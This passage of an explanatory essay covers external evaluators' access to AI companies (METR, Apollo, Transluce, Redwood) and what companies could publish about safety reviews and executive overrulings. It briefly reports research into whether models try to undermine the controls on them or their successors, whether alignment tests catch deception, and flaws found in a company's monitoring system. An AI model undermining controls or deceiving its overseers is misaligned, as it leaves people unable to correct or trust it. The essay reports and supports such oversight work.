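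Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow subject and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier would see more and could publish without approval, subject to redactions that they could challenge.

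In a pilot review in July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system for three weeks. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. The company received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers could therefore learn that the system had serious flaws but could not judge how much the summary left out.

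On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They are mostly studying technical questions. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, as it explained in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its announcement, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

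An evaluator with one of these assignments might find that a test was weak, but would probably learn only by accident if an executive had ignored the Safety Advisory Group. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. She said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report.

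Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A worried employee therefore couldn't discuss her concerns with Apollo without OpenAI knowing, which could easily discourage her. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that there are no agreed standards yet for this kind of work. It expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

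In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Both points seem right. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to tell a clean result from an investigation in which Apollo could not look in the right place.

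### Why companies keep decisions secret

Companies have three good reasons not to publish everything their reviewers write.

A review can contain trade secrets. If reviewers explain that a new training method made a model dangerous, a competitor learns about the method. Anthropic gives this as one reason for using evaluators, who can see information about computing power and training that the company does not want to publish. But the same information can be essential to understanding a risk. A source told Reuters that this had led to disputes between companies and evaluators over redactions.

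Security is another reason to withhold details, but it justifies delay more often than permanent secrecy, because disclosing a flaw is usually less dangerous once the company has fixed it. Instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous, so reviewers should never publish them.

The third reason is candour. A reviewer who expects her notes to become public may write fewer of them, or discuss her worst fears only in person. Committee members need to be able to call a colleague's project a bad idea, change their minds, and ask questions that turn out to be foolish. Published minutes would also give lawyers material for lawsuits, which might lead a company to stop keeping proper records.

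These reasons apply only weakly to totals. A company can report that it refused 12 projects and that executives reversed two of those refusals without revealing a training method, a security flaw or a reviewer's name. The number of reversals might embarrass the company, but it isn't a trade secret.

Companies can often publish reasons safely too. Google explained why it turned down lending deals, and Microsoft explained why it turned down police in California, both without naming the customers. An anonymised entry might read: "An insurer wanted to predict which customers would become ill. Reviewers refused because the customers had not agreed to this use of their records. The sales team appealed, and executives upheld the refusal." A patient group or a regulator would learn from this what the company refuses to do, and a competitor would gain very little.

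Anonymity works less well when there are few cases. Microsoft can hide one customer among hundreds of Sensitive Uses cases a year, but OpenAI releases so few major models that readers could guess which one its reviewers had tried to stop. OpenAI could wait a year before publishing the case, or give the details to an outside evaluator who would publish a conclusion. A delay would make the information less useful to people deciding whether to use the model, but they would still learn whether the company tends to listen to its reviewers.

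### A minimum that companies could publish

The table lists seven things a company could publish every year and shows whether outsiders could already find them in public accounts in early December 2026. "Partly" means that an important piece is missing.

| Yearly disclosure | Google | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse a project, and who can overrule them | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
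| Number of cases reviewed | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Number approved, changed, withdrawn and refused | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reasons for refusals or restrictions, without names | Old examples | One example | Old examples | Recent examples | One example | No |
| Number of times executives overruled reviewers | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Launches that skipped or shortened a review | No | No | No | No | No | No |
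| An outsider's check of past decisions | No | No | No | Pilots on narrower subjects | Partly, through METR | Privacy programme only |

Google DeepMind limited the release of Gemini 4 Argon. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too risky to release without tight restrictions because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Both companies made these decisions public because customers would have noticed them anyway. They have less reason to disclose a decision about a model or feature that nobody outside was expecting.

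Microsoft could probably fill in the third row most easily. It already counts its cases and records them in a central system, so it would mainly have to add up the outcomes. It should count withdrawn and changed projects as well as refusals, since outsiders can learn little from a refusal rate alone. Google could start by updating the figure it reported for 2022, which was "hundreds" of reviews.

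The row on overrulings would take more work, because someone has to write down the reviewers' recommendation before the executives meet. Otherwise a reviewer who sees which way the discussion is going can soften her advice, and the company can truthfully report that nobody overruled her. In the dispute over Bard, for example, if Google had kept the first version of the risk assessment as the official recommendation, Jen Gennai could still have corrected it, but both versions would have been on file.

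Companies would also need a definition of a skipped review that executives could not easily get around. OpenAI, for example, could list every new model it gave to outsiders in a year and mark the ones its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed. A model that only slightly improved on an approved one might not need another review, but the list would still include it and name the rule that exempted it. That way, nobody could settle whether a model needed review by citing private legal advice.

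A dishonest company could still publish false numbers, but California's SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. If a company reported that its executives had never overruled a safety reviewer on such a risk, an employee who knew otherwise could take the evidence to the attorney general. Most companies don't currently publish how often executives overrule safety reviewers, so their employees have no such claim to dispute.
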